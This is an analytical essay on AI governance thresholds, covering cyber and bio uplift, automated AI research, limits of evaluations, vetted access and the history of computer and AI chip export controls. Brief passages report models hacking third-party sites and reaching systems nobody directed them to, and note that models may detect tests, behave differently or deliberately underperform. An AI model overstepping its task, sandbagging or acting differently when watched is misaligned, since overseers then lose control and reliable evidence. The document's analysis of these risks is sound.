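Who benefits from the discovery of a software flaw depends on what happens next. Anthropic's Glasswing project uses AI to find flaws in other people's software so they can be fixed, and the company keeps a public ledger of the results. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers, a repair rate of about 4%. Some of the rest may have been fixed since without anyone updating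 the ledger, but the maintainers plainly cannot keep up.

The wider figures are harder to interpret. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports more than 100,000 recorded flaws by mid-November. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, so the number of exploited flaws has also about doubled. But defenders know about the flaws that are recorded, and if AI merely helped them find ones that attackers would have found anyway, the count would rise sharply while the software got safer.

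Developers try to draw finer lines within cybersecurity. Anthropic lets anyone use Claude Fable 5.1, the public version of Mythos 5.1, to look for vulnerabilities in source code, but blocks other requests that could serve an attack. This presumably favours defenders, who are more likely to have the source code, although anyone can download open-source code. The model itself is not much help in telling defenders from attackers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports a test of the model as an agent without its usual outer safeguards. Of the models compared, Opus 5.5 assisted most often with legitimate and dual-use security tasks and refused malicious requests least often.

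The cyber threshold poses a further problem for rival states because their armed forces and intelligence agencies also want the offensive side of the skill, and they regard it as ordinary competition. A ban above OpenAI's Critical level would remove a flagship commercial product, a tool for defenders and a military asset at once. Leaving the skill out of an agreement would also be risky, since the models that hacked third-party sites in July 2026 used it to reach systems nobody had directed them to.

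### Medicine and weapons

The same knowledge of biology can help a student understand an infection or help someone cause one. Evaluators look for "uplift", meaning how much more people can do with a model than without it. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and it treats Opus 5.5 as having the same ability.

The evidence for greater uplift is mixed. SecureBio found GPT-6.2 Astra highly capable but not distinctly better than earlier models, with higher scores on some biology tests and lower scores on others. The Mythos 5.2 exercise found large time savings but weak judgement about what would work. Both sets of tests score answers and written plans, and a successful experiment takes more than a good plan, so the results are probably better evidence of access to expertise than of how many people could carry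 out an attack.

Rivals could agree more easily on biological weapons than on any other capability in the frameworks. Neither the United States nor China gains anything from letting strangers make these weapons, and the Biological Weapons Convention already forbids both governments to have them. Only a fairly small group of professionals has a legitimate need for the riskiest help. In the simple model of restraint, a rule that restricts this help for everyone else leaves *s*, the share of ordinary advantage that a state keeps, close to 1.

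Such a rule would limit what the public can get out of a model, but the model would keep the underlying ability. SecureBio's testing shows that the two are only loosely connected. An early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with its outer filters switched off, rarely refused one class of harmful request. SecureBio reported preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated versions on 6 November, and the replacement refused every request of that kind. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout. It is good that a developer can repair a safeguard in about a week, but a rival government might worry that the developer could presumably remove one just as fast.

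### AI that does AI research

Automated AI research is the capability that matters most for an agreement on frontier risk, and the one developers would be most reluctant to give up. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured part of it in *TasteVal* by giving Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, but a fixed coding agent ran the experiments, so that the result would depend more on scientific judgement than on programming skill. Compared with the best attempt on each task among 24 human experts, Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient in its use of experimental compute, and this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

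Eight tasks are not many, and choosing experiments is only one part of research. But a company that could get the same answers for less than half the compute would want to, and it would use the skill to make its chatbot cheaper or its medical model more accurate. Hendrycks and Khoja most fear the same skill being used to design a more capable successor, but choosing good experiments looks the same in either case.

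Anthropic's threshold for this capability reflects both of the fears the dividing line is supposed to separate. The company wants extra precautions where rapid research could threaten international security or cause "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power". It will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress reaches double its earlier pace and automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

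Doubling the pace of progress is a bigger change than it sounds. In Anthropic's example, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one, a gain of 9 × 9 = 81. If compute still grows only threefold, algorithmic efficiency has to improve 27-fold, which normally takes three years.

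Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, takes the calculation a step further. Researchers need compute for their experiments as well as time to think. Suppose the two are equally important, so that

research output ∝ √(labour × experimental compute).

If output grows with the square root of labour, a laboratory needs nine times as much labour to triple its output with the same compute. Cotra puts the range at four to nine times, and at about ten once she allows for good ideas becoming harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. The square-root formula is a convenient guess, and people are poor judges of their own productivity. But if the calculation is even roughly right, a laboratory will have changed radically by the time it reaches the threshold, so the threshold would provide a warning rather late.

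Whether Anthropic has reached the threshold is disputed. In August 2026 the company wrote in a public report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the report was less definite, with a central estimate just below two and a statement that exceeding two was plausible. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had access to the private version and calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but thought they had plausibly crossed the threshold.

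Cotra works at METR but took no part in that assessment. She thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold, because its models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. Mowshowitz also objects to the company's decision in November that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it. In its share filing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

These people are working with nearly the same number, but they can still disagree because the threshold also depends on how long the faster pace has lasted, what it is compared with and what caused it. Anthropic reworded the threshold in April and again in July. Under the July wording, AI that merely compensates for a slowdown elsewhere does not count as a dramatic acceleration, even if progress would have been far slower without it. That choice is defensible, but the company concedes that the threshold "has proven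 difficult to operationalize". If a treaty obligation began at a factor of two, a laboratory measured at 1.97 would have a strong incentive to dispute the remaining 1.5%.

The company's position shows how closely AI's commercial and dangerous sides are connected. In September, as Brinsa notes, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies to slow down because AI was doing more and more of the work of creating its successors, and in November the company released a stronger model.

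### What the tests can't settle

Capabilities can be tested only after training, which is the main reason MIRI's treaty draft settles for drawing the line by compute. Forecasts help somewhat. OpenAI, for example, warned that Astra might reach the Critical level when it did not yet have the evidence to confirm this. But Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models grow. By the time a test finds such a change, someone may already have stolen the model, or the laboratory may already be using it internally.

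Even a good test becomes saturated once models answer nearly every question correctly, and it then cannot show whether the next model is slightly better or far better. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold of the time, but added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It relied partly on a survey of how people used its models. METR (2026) reviewed the resulting risk report in May and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR judged that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion.

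A capable model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, or deliberately underperform. Anthropic lists the first possibility among its limitations too. Evaluators can sometimes detect this by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but InfoQ reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning substantially harder to monitor.

Because of these problems, tests are much better at showing that a model has a capability than that it lacks one. A working exploit is conclusive, but a failed attempt might mean that the model is weak, that it held back or that the evaluators didn't try hard enough. A government with something to hide can choose evaluators who don't try very hard. A treaty would depend on the less reliable kind of evidence, because each side would need to show that its models lack the forbidden ability.

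A thorough test also exposes confidential information. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive private data, then removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. The arrangement was voluntary, and METR does not build competing models. An inspector from a rival state would need at least as much access and would work for a competitor. Coe and Vaynman's problem, that the inspection that proves compliance also exposes things worth stealing, is especially acute when inspectors are examining a country's best model.

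### Thresholds without numbers

A precise rule might still reassure a rival that couldn't see the evidence, but the frameworks offer few. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the nonprofit SaferAI, graded the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 54%.

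The results on thresholds were among the worst. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, which is the most harm, and the highest chance of it, that a company will accept. Their thresholds often depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. Safeguards against loss of control were also badly underdeveloped, and companies tended to describe research they hoped to do. Some companies measured their risk against their competitors' risk, which would allow all of them to lower their standards together.

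The grades deserve some caution because they depend on subjective judgement and cover what companies wrote down, which may be better or worse than what they do. It is also a little harsh to hold a three-year-old practice to the standards of nuclear engineering. Anthropic has since rewritten its framework and added one clear number, the doubling of the pace of progress. The dispute over 1.97 suggests that a number doesn't help much when people disagree about how to measure it.

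Nobody knows how to estimate the probability of disaster from a model's capabilities. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on the best method. Engineers can estimate the risk of a reactor accident because they can list most of the ways a reactor fails. No one has such a list for a general-purpose model, which works in open-ended settings.

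Chinese experts have shown some interest in defining the frontier by capability. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) had co-leaders from Beijing and Cambridge, and contributors from Huawei, Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and SaferAI. They define frontier AI by its capabilities, "without fixed thresholds for parameters or training compute", and expect the boundary to move as models gain tools and permissions. For harms that would be widespread and hard to reverse, they recommend testing models before deployment and setting capability thresholds in advance.

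The agreement between people from both sides is encouraging. But a definition that keeps changing suits researchers better than inspectors, who need to know whether a model is covered on the day they inspect it. The contributors also left military settings out of their study, while acknowledging the risks there. This keeps the subject manageable, but it leaves open what happens when a military has a model above a capability threshold.

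### Sorting the users instead

A developer may be able to tell defenders from attackers even when its model cannot. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model sold under two names. Claude Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos has looser safeguards, and organisations have to apply for it through programmes that verify people working in cybersecurity or the life sciences. A hospital's verified security team can therefore get help that Claude Fable would refuse.

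Vetting customers is the best answer so far to dual use within a single capability. It separates the uses by what a developer can learn about the customer, such as their employer, purpose and past requests. Customers who haven't been vetted face more restrictions. Anthropic set the filters on Fable 5.1 cautiously and accepts that they block some harmless requests. Vetting also favours established institutions over talented amateurs, and it fails if a customer lies well or someone steals the model. Developers of open-weight models can't use it.

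Vetted access works between rival states where both fear the same third party. The US and Chinese governments could each require their companies to keep dangerous biological help from the general public. Each could check much of the other's compliance by opening an account and testing the public version, without seeing the model's parameters or training data. Neither could see what the other's approved users get, but it may not need to for this purpose.

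The method does little to restrain states. Each government would decide who counts as trustworthy at home, and it would certainly approve its own army and intelligence services. An American company can refuse Mythos to the Chinese military, but that is part of the competition and does not restrain the American side. A company that refuses its own government may end up in court, as Anthropic did over Claude. Rivals could exchange lists of approved users, but a list that included the users they most wanted to know about would itself be a military secret.

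Vetting does even less to prevent loss of control, because knowing who is using a model doesn't establish what the model will do. A developer's own researchers have the freest access to a new model, and no outside programme vets them. Anthropic acknowledges part of this problem. It recommends that, once a model can automate research, developers restrict and monitor even their most privileged staff, including the chief executive, and show that the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe on its own. Developers would apply these controls internally, so a foreign government would have to take their word for it or find a way to verify them.

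## Export thresholds for supercomputers and AI chips

The best-documented attempt to set a numerical threshold for a dual-use computing technology began in the United States in the early 1990s. Supercomputers at the time could forecast the weather or simulate a nuclear explosion, and officials used a machine's speed to decide which foreign buyers needed a licence. Within ten years they had raised the threshold almost a thousandfold. Since 2022 they have applied similar rules to AI chips.

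### Counting theoretical operations

Officials rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The rating measured raw speed, but *Export Controls* (1998), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, GAO, notes that it did not show how well a machine would do a particular job.

MTOPS measures how many operations a computer can do per second, whereas training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. A computer rated at 7,000 MTOPS can do at most 7 billion operations a second, or about 6 × 10^14 a day. It would need about 45 million years to do the 10^25 operations at which the EU's extra duties for AI models begin.

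The early limits were simple because only a few supercomputers existed and American firms made nearly all of them. According to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), the Commerce Department required a licence in 1992 to export any computer above 195 MTOPS, and raised the limit to 1,500 in 1994. By then computers were improving so fast that the government wanted a better way to choose the limit.

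### The control range

The Commerce and Defense Departments commissioned a study from Stanford University. In *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), the researchers tested the assumptions behind the controls and looked for limits that could work. Their 1998 follow-up, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, sets out three premises:

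1. Some problems of great importance to national security need high-performance computers, and cannot be solved well without them.
2. Some countries of concern have the scientific and military means to work on these problems.
3. The computers have features that allow effective control.

The premises imply an upper and a lower bound on any useful limit. Let *R* be the least computing power that an important military application requires, and let *A* be the most that a determined buyer can obtain whatever the rules are. A threshold *T* does its job only if

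*A* ≤ *T* ≤ *R*.

Let *T* be the export threshold, *A* the performance a buyer can get anyway, and *R* the performance a military application requires. If *T* is below *A*, exporters need licences for machines that the buyer can already get elsewhere. If *T* is above *R*, the buyer can run the application on a machine that needs no licence. The levels between *A* and *R* are the control range. Once *A* rises above *R*, no threshold can stop the buyer from running the application.

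The 1995 study put *A* at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS and expected it to reach 7,000 by 1997. Many American national security programs ran on computers of about 7,000 MTOPS, and many others needed 10,000 or more. A threshold between 7,000 and 10,000 could still restrict the computers needed for the more demanding programs, but soon no threshold would be able to restrict those used for the others.

The study set the limit of control at 7,000 MTOPS, based on how hard computers were to track. A computer model is harder to track if it is small, cheap and easy to upgrade, and if the maker sells many units, especially through resellers. The study judged that a model became uncontrollable after about two years on the market, because owners were by then replacing their machines and the maker might no longer know where the old ones went. It concluded that effective control below 7,000 MTOPS would cost government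 and industry too much. "Uncontrollable" therefore meant too expensive to track, which is a weaker claim than impossible to track.

### One limit for civilians, another for armies

In January 1996 the Clinton administration raised the general limit from 1,500 to 2,000 MTOPS and sorted countries into four tiers. Exports to Western Europe and Japan needed no licence, while exports to states such as Iran and North Korea were practically forbidden. China and Russia were in the third tier, where the limit depended on the buyer. Civilian customers could buy computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence, but military customers and weapons programs needed one from 2,000 MTOPS.

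The civilian limit matched the study's estimate for 1997. The military limit was well below the level the study considered controllable even in 1995, and officials could not explain to GAO how they had chosen it. A lower military limit makes sense if exporters can tell when they are selling to a military, but they often couldn't, because many state-owned Chinese companies had close military ties and exporters lacked intelligence that might have helped.

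Inspections after delivery did little to solve this. China did not allow them before June 1998, when it reportedly agreed to them, and a visit normally confirmed only that the computer was still where it should be. Officials at American nuclear laboratories told GAO that it was easy to hide what a computer was doing. Experts could have learned more from the computer's internal records, but that would have been expensive and intrusive.

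A Russian nuclear weapons laboratory illegally obtained 17 American computers under these rules, and an IBM subsidiary paid an $8.5 million fine. Washington wanted the IBM machines back, but McLoughlin and Fergusson report that after two years of talks Russia moved them to a new commercial computing centre in the same town. The move satisfied the distinction between military and civilian users, though it is hard to say how much it reduced the risk. The United States dropped the separate military limit for supercomputers in 2000.

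### What the auditors disputed

The first of GAO's two main criticisms of the Stanford study was that it had no data or analysis showing that computers below 7,000 MTOPS were uncontrollable. Its criteria were vague. For instance, the number of machines at which tracking becomes difficult could be anything from 200 to several thousand. The study called the cost of stopping leaks to countries of concern intolerable but did not estimate it.

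The second criticism, aimed at the second premise, was that the study discussed only American military uses of powerful computers, although the government had asked the researchers to assess what countries of concern could do with them. The study's principal author answered that the data were insufficient because the US government did not collect them systematically, and the study had itself recommended that the government start doing so. This is a fair defence of the researchers, but it does little to justify the government's decision to raise the limits anyway.

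The two sides also disagreed about what made a computer available. GAO asked whether China or Russia could buy comparable machines from other countries without restrictions. It found that above 2,000 MTOPS they mostly could not, since Japan, Germany and Britain had similar controls. The study also treated American computers as available if they might escape the controls through resale. The Commerce Department called GAO's approach a Cold War concept, but when GAO asked for evidence supporting the department's approach, it produced no further research.

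Later events support the study's claim about the direction of change, but not necessarily its date. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, and nobody could have kept them from a foreign army. It is much less clear that computers running at 7,000 MTOPS were already beyond control in 1997. A stricter limit might have delayed some buyers for a few years.

The Energy Department supplied part of the missing threat assessment in June 1998, two and a half years after the decision. It found that how much a fast computer would help a nuclear program depended on the complexity of the weapon and, even more, on good data from past tests. China stood to gain the most. Russia had less to gain because it had already tested so much, and a newcomer building a simple bomb could manage with personal computers. *R* therefore differed by buyer, so a single number for all of China's tier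 could only be a rough compromise.

### A limit that doubled every year

The government kept raising the limit for China, Russia and similar countries. The dates below are those of the announcements, except for 1996.

| Date | Limit for civilian buyers, in MTOPS | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | Same limit for military buyers |
| 1994 | 1,500 | Same limit for military buyers |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 for military buyers |
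| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 for military buyers |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Took effect in August |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Separate military limit ended during the year |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | President Clinton supported ending the controls |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Took effect in March |
| December 2005 | New measure | Supplier countries agreed to replace MTOPS |

From 1992 to 2002, the limit doubled about once a year. Intel's new Itanium processor reportedly prompted the last increase. A single Itanium scored 6,500 MTOPS, nearly the entire civilian limit of 1996. A popular server with 32 of them scored 190,000 MTOPS, and the new limit was exactly high enough to allow it.

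According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, GAO found that the Clinton administration had based its decisions on the availability of computers, not on an assessment of the security risks. Officials raised the limit as *A* rose and paid little attention to *R*. Keeping up with *A* made sense, because a limit below *A* achieves nothing, but a government that looks only at *A* can raise the limit past *R* without noticing. It will then keep issuing licences long after they have stopped protecting anything.

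### How clusters weakened the measure

MTOPS worked best when a supercomputer was one large machine. By the 1990s, users commonly linked many ordinary computers into a cluster that shared a job. Under a limit of 7,000 MTOPS, a buyer could order ten computers of 1,000 MTOPS each without a licence and connect them. For a job that splits into independent parts, the cluster might approach 10,000 MTOPS. If the parts depend on each other's results, the processors spend much of their time waiting and the cluster is far slower. Rating each machine separately therefore missed the cluster's power, and adding up the ratings could greatly overstate it.

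Buyers could also upgrade a single computer after delivery by adding processors, sometimes without the maker's knowledge. The Stanford researchers proposed in 1998 that officials rate each machine at the highest level it could reach, which would deal with upgrades but not clusters. GAO asked American agencies that year for cases of countries of concern boosting exported machines past the limits, and the agencies had none. In 1999, however, a U.S. House committee reported that Chinese users were linking less powerful computers together.

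The 1998 follow-up judged the controls "still viable, although much weaker than in the past". It had become difficult to find an extremely important application that a country of concern was likely to pursue and that limits at a controllable level of computing would seriously hold back. By 2001, GAO, the Defense Science Board and the Center for Strategic and International Studies had all called for an end to MTOPS. Besides the problem of clusters, they objected that MTOPS ignored factors that affect real speed, such as the time a computer takes to fetch data from memory. Its defenders thought an imperfect common measure was better than none.

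The replacement measure came from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls. It counts additions and multiplications per second on numbers at least 64 bits long, in weighted trillions. The new measure suited scientific computing better, but it still measured speed.

### From computers to AI chips

In October 2022 the United States began to restrict exports of AI chips to China. According to SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on the chip industry, a chip needed a licence if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and also had a performance score of at least 4,800. The score was the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it worked on, which put arithmetic on numbers of different lengths on one scale. A chip that does 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers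 scores 300 × 16 = 4,800, and so does one that does 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers.

Connection speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Around 2000, critics of MTOPS had suggested controlling the connections between computers for a similar reason. But a chip had to exceed both limits to need a licence, so the American chip designer Nvidia could avoid the requirement by staying under one of them. It produced the A800, a version of its A100 chip, for the Chinese market. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports* reported that the connection speed fell from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and that little else changed. By late 2023, according to SemiAnalysis, Nvidia had shipped hundreds of thousands of A800s and similar H800s to China.

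American officials decided that such chips were nearly as good for training AI, and in October 2023 they removed connection speed from the test, according to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They kept the figure of 4,800 for what they now called total processing performance (TPP). Rhodium Group's *All In US Places a Big Bet with October 17 Controls* (2023) says the controls also covered chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a high performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area. The density limit was 5.92 per square millimetre.

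The density threshold addressed the cluster problem. A company could otherwise replace one chip scoring 4,800 with two scoring 2,400. Under the density threshold, each smaller chip escapes this part of the rule only if its area is more than 2,400 ÷ 5.92, or about 405 square millimetres. The buyer can still combine the chips, but has to pay for more silicon to do the same work.

The 2022 rule also defined a supercomputer. The definition, as quoted by KPMG, requires at least 10^17 operations per second on 64-bit numbers within 41,600 cubic feet, about 1,200 cubic metres. The size limit distinguishes a single installation from unconnected computers spread across a country, but it is less suitable for a training run that a company spreads over several buildings.

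### The H200 ceiling

In December 2025 President Trump announced that he would allow sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a more powerful chip than those the 2023 rule had targeted, in return for a 25% fee to the American government, according to the law firm Pillsbury. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security dated 15 January, put this into effect. Chinese buyers still need a licence, but officials now consider each application on its merits if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Above either limit, they presume that the application should be denied.

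Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* lists a TPP of 15,832 for the H200, more than three times the 2023 figure, and a TPP of 20,800 for AMD's rival MI325X. The rule names both as examples, so its ceiling appears to be based on these products, much as the 190,000 MTOPS limit was based on a popular server, and neither limit marks a point at which something becomes dangerous.

The rule also limits exports of a chip to China, measured by total TPP, to half of what the maker has shipped for use in the United States, and it requires an independent American laboratory to test samples from each shipment. Military users may not receive the chips or access them remotely. The rule therefore separates military from civilian buyers again, and the exporter has to establish which category a buyer belongs to.

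A performance limit on each chip does not limit the total computing power a buyer can assemble. Suppose a Chinese company legally acquired 50,000 H200s, a number chosen for illustration. Running at full speed on 16-bit numbers, they would perform 10^26 operations, California's threshold for frontier models, in about 23 days. Real training is slower, but not by enough to put that threshold out of reach.

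Actual trade has been erratic. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that by July more buyers had licenses but almost no chips had been delivered. Nvidia then sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's family in the quarter to 25 October. In November its interim chief executive said the company had stopped shipping them, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (Reuters, 2026). She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. The company's decision did not change the legal ceiling.

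### Chips that never enter China

A Chinese company can rent computing power without importing a chip. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, gives the example of a Singapore-based firm that serves Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), American officials had already said in May that the licence requirement covers a Chinese company's subsidiaries wherever they are, but a foreign data centre that rents out its own chips is not a subsidiary.

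The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre anywhere that will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to obtain one. Exports of the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, because officials see a higher risk that chips will be passed on from there. American companies are exempt from this requirement.

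Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that "significant" means a combined total processing performance (TPP) above 12,000,000, or about 758 H200s. Running at full speed on 16-bit numbers, these chips would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in 154 days. They would reach 10^24, the level at which MIRI's draft treaty would ban training, in 15 days. The new rule therefore comes much closer to limiting training runs than a ceiling on single chips does.

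The rule handles clusters by adding together "linked" data centres, which share resources and work as a unified whole. Morrison Foerster advises operators to check whether their sites count as linked and to consider serving Chinese customers from separate facilities. A customer could presumably also avoid the limit by renting slightly less than that amount from each of several unconnected operators, much as buyers could once buy ten small computers instead of one large one. This works less well for training one large model, because the chips need to communicate constantly.

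There is also an exception for systems that recommend products or videos to customers, because officials consider them less of a threat. This spares a large and mostly harmless business, but companies could use the same chips to train a language model at other times.

### When the rival has to agree

Export controls on supercomputers required the selling countries to cooperate, but did not require China or Russia to accept limits on their own computers. The United States and Japan, the two main producers, agreed in 1984 to coordinate their sales. When the United States raised its limit under the agreement to 2,000 MTOPS in 1993, Japan protested and raised its own only to 1,500.

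AI chip controls have a similar purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains that they restrict China's ability to obtain technology for modernising its armed forces. The January 2026 rule adds that its conditions should help prevent China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. These rules do not restrict what American laboratories train, so they would not stop even the most dangerous project if it were in California.

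A limit on frontier risk would have to apply to both the United States and China, but the same computing cap could restrict one much more than the other. A cap above what Chinese laboratories could manage with the chips they had, but below what American ones could, would restrain only the Americans. Washington might then be the harder side to persuade. After four years of chip controls, Beijing might suspect that any American proposal to limit computing was another attempt to hold China back.

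The control range still applies to a shared limit, but *R* is far harder to estimate. In the 1990s analysts could list American weapons programs and the computers they ran on. Even that list was a loose guide to what the work required, since engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a computer of 958 MTOPS and the first atomic bombs with slide rules. No such list exists for a severe loss of control, because no system has yet caused one. Better algorithms also lower *R*, so officials who raised an AI limit whenever chips improved, as they did with MTOPS, could be moving it in the wrong direction.

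Agreement between governments could make the other end of the range easier to maintain. The Stanford researchers assumed that controllability depends on how much people will pay for tracking. If so, two governments that feared the same catastrophe might accept costs that no computer exporter would have tolerated in 1996. Each could register the large clusters on its own territory, including those built from Chinese chips that American export rules do not cover. *A* would then depend less on what a government could buy and more on how much computing power it could hide from the other.

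## How the line moves as AI capabilities spread

The control range for supercomputers narrowed in the 1990s mainly because ordinary machines got faster. Buyers could obtain more computing power each year (*A* rose), while the power a given weapons program needed (*R*) changed much less. For AI, the range narrows from both ends, because chips keep getting cheaper and more plentiful (*A* rises) and researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations (*R* falls).

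Suppose a dangerous capability takes a training run of 10^26 FLOP today, and the largest run a group could carry out without permission is 10^24. (Both numbers are invented.) Suppose also that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, so that the same capability needs a third as much training compute as it did the year before. After *t* years it needs

*R* = 10^26 ÷ 3^*t*.

That is 10^25 after about 2.1 years and 10^24 after about 4.2. If *A* stayed at 10^24, some threshold could still stop the group for 4.2 years. If *A* instead grows by a factor of *g* each year, the range closes after

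*t* = log 100 ÷ (log 3 + log *g*) years,

where 100 is the ratio of *R* to *A* at the start. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, report that the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips doubled about every two years. For a group with a fixed budget, *g* is then about 1.4 and the range closes in 3.2 years. If the group's runs grew fivefold a year, which is the pace Bengio and colleagues give for the largest training runs, it would close in 1.7.

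A treaty could limit *A* by capping the number of chips people hold, but that would not stop *R* from falling. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored buildings. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, so 16 of them would need about two years at full speed to perform 10^24 operations.

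### How fast the requirement falls

Tripling is a convenient assumption, but measured rates vary widely. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that language model training became about 3,360 times as efficient over a decade, well below the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated earlier. The gain also depends on the size of the training run, and might be only 20-fold for a tiny run of 10^16 FLOP.

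| Fall in compute needed, per year | Basis | Years from 10^26 to 10^25 | Years from 10^26 to 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.35-fold | 20-fold in ten years (tiny runs) | 7.7 | 15.4 |
| 2.25-fold | 3,360-fold in ten years | 2.8 | 5.7 |
| 2.7-fold | 22,000-fold in ten years | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 3-fold | The assumption above | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 27-fold | Anthropic's example of AI progress at double its normal pace | 0.7 | 1.4 |

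For large runs, the two ten-year estimates differ by only about six months on the timing of the first tenfold fall, even though their totals differ more than sixfold. The bigger uncertainty is whether the past decade is any guide to the future. Nobody has measured a 27-fold rate, but if AI speeds up AI research as much as Anthropic's threshold describes, a limit could go out of date while a legislature was still debating it.

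The gains also arrive unevenly. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72% of the improvement, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from an older type of network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. A treaty that lowered its threshold threefold every January would be too strict after a year of little progress and far too loose after another change like the transformer.

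*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) checks its estimates of progress more directly by looking for later models that match an earlier model's ability with less training compute, and by comparing models from different dates that used the same amount. Both comparisons can also be made with the figures Epoch AI publishes for its capabilities index, which combines many tests into one score. GPT-4, released in March 2023, used about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in training and scored 126. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight Chinese model from December 2025, used a fifth as much and scored 146. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP automatically covers GPT-4 but not the much more capable DeepSeek-V3.2.

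DeepSeek's scores on Epoch AI's index rose with almost no increase in training compute. The May 2025 version of R1 scored 142 with 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP, and just over six months later V3.2 scored about four points more with 4.2 × 10^24. That is roughly eight points a year, compared with 14 points a year for the best models of any size since September 2024. The error ranges of the two DeepSeek scores overlap, so their pace is only a rough indication.

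Other pairs give absurd results, and an official resetting a treaty limit would have to work with data like these. xAI's Grok 4, which scored 147 in July 2025, took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train by Epoch AI's speculative estimate. Less than seven months later, Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 148 with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about 86 times less. Algorithms did not improve 86-fold in that time. xAI may have used its compute inefficiently, Moonshot may have learned from other companies' models, and both models do some of their computing when they answer.

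### Ways out of the laboratory

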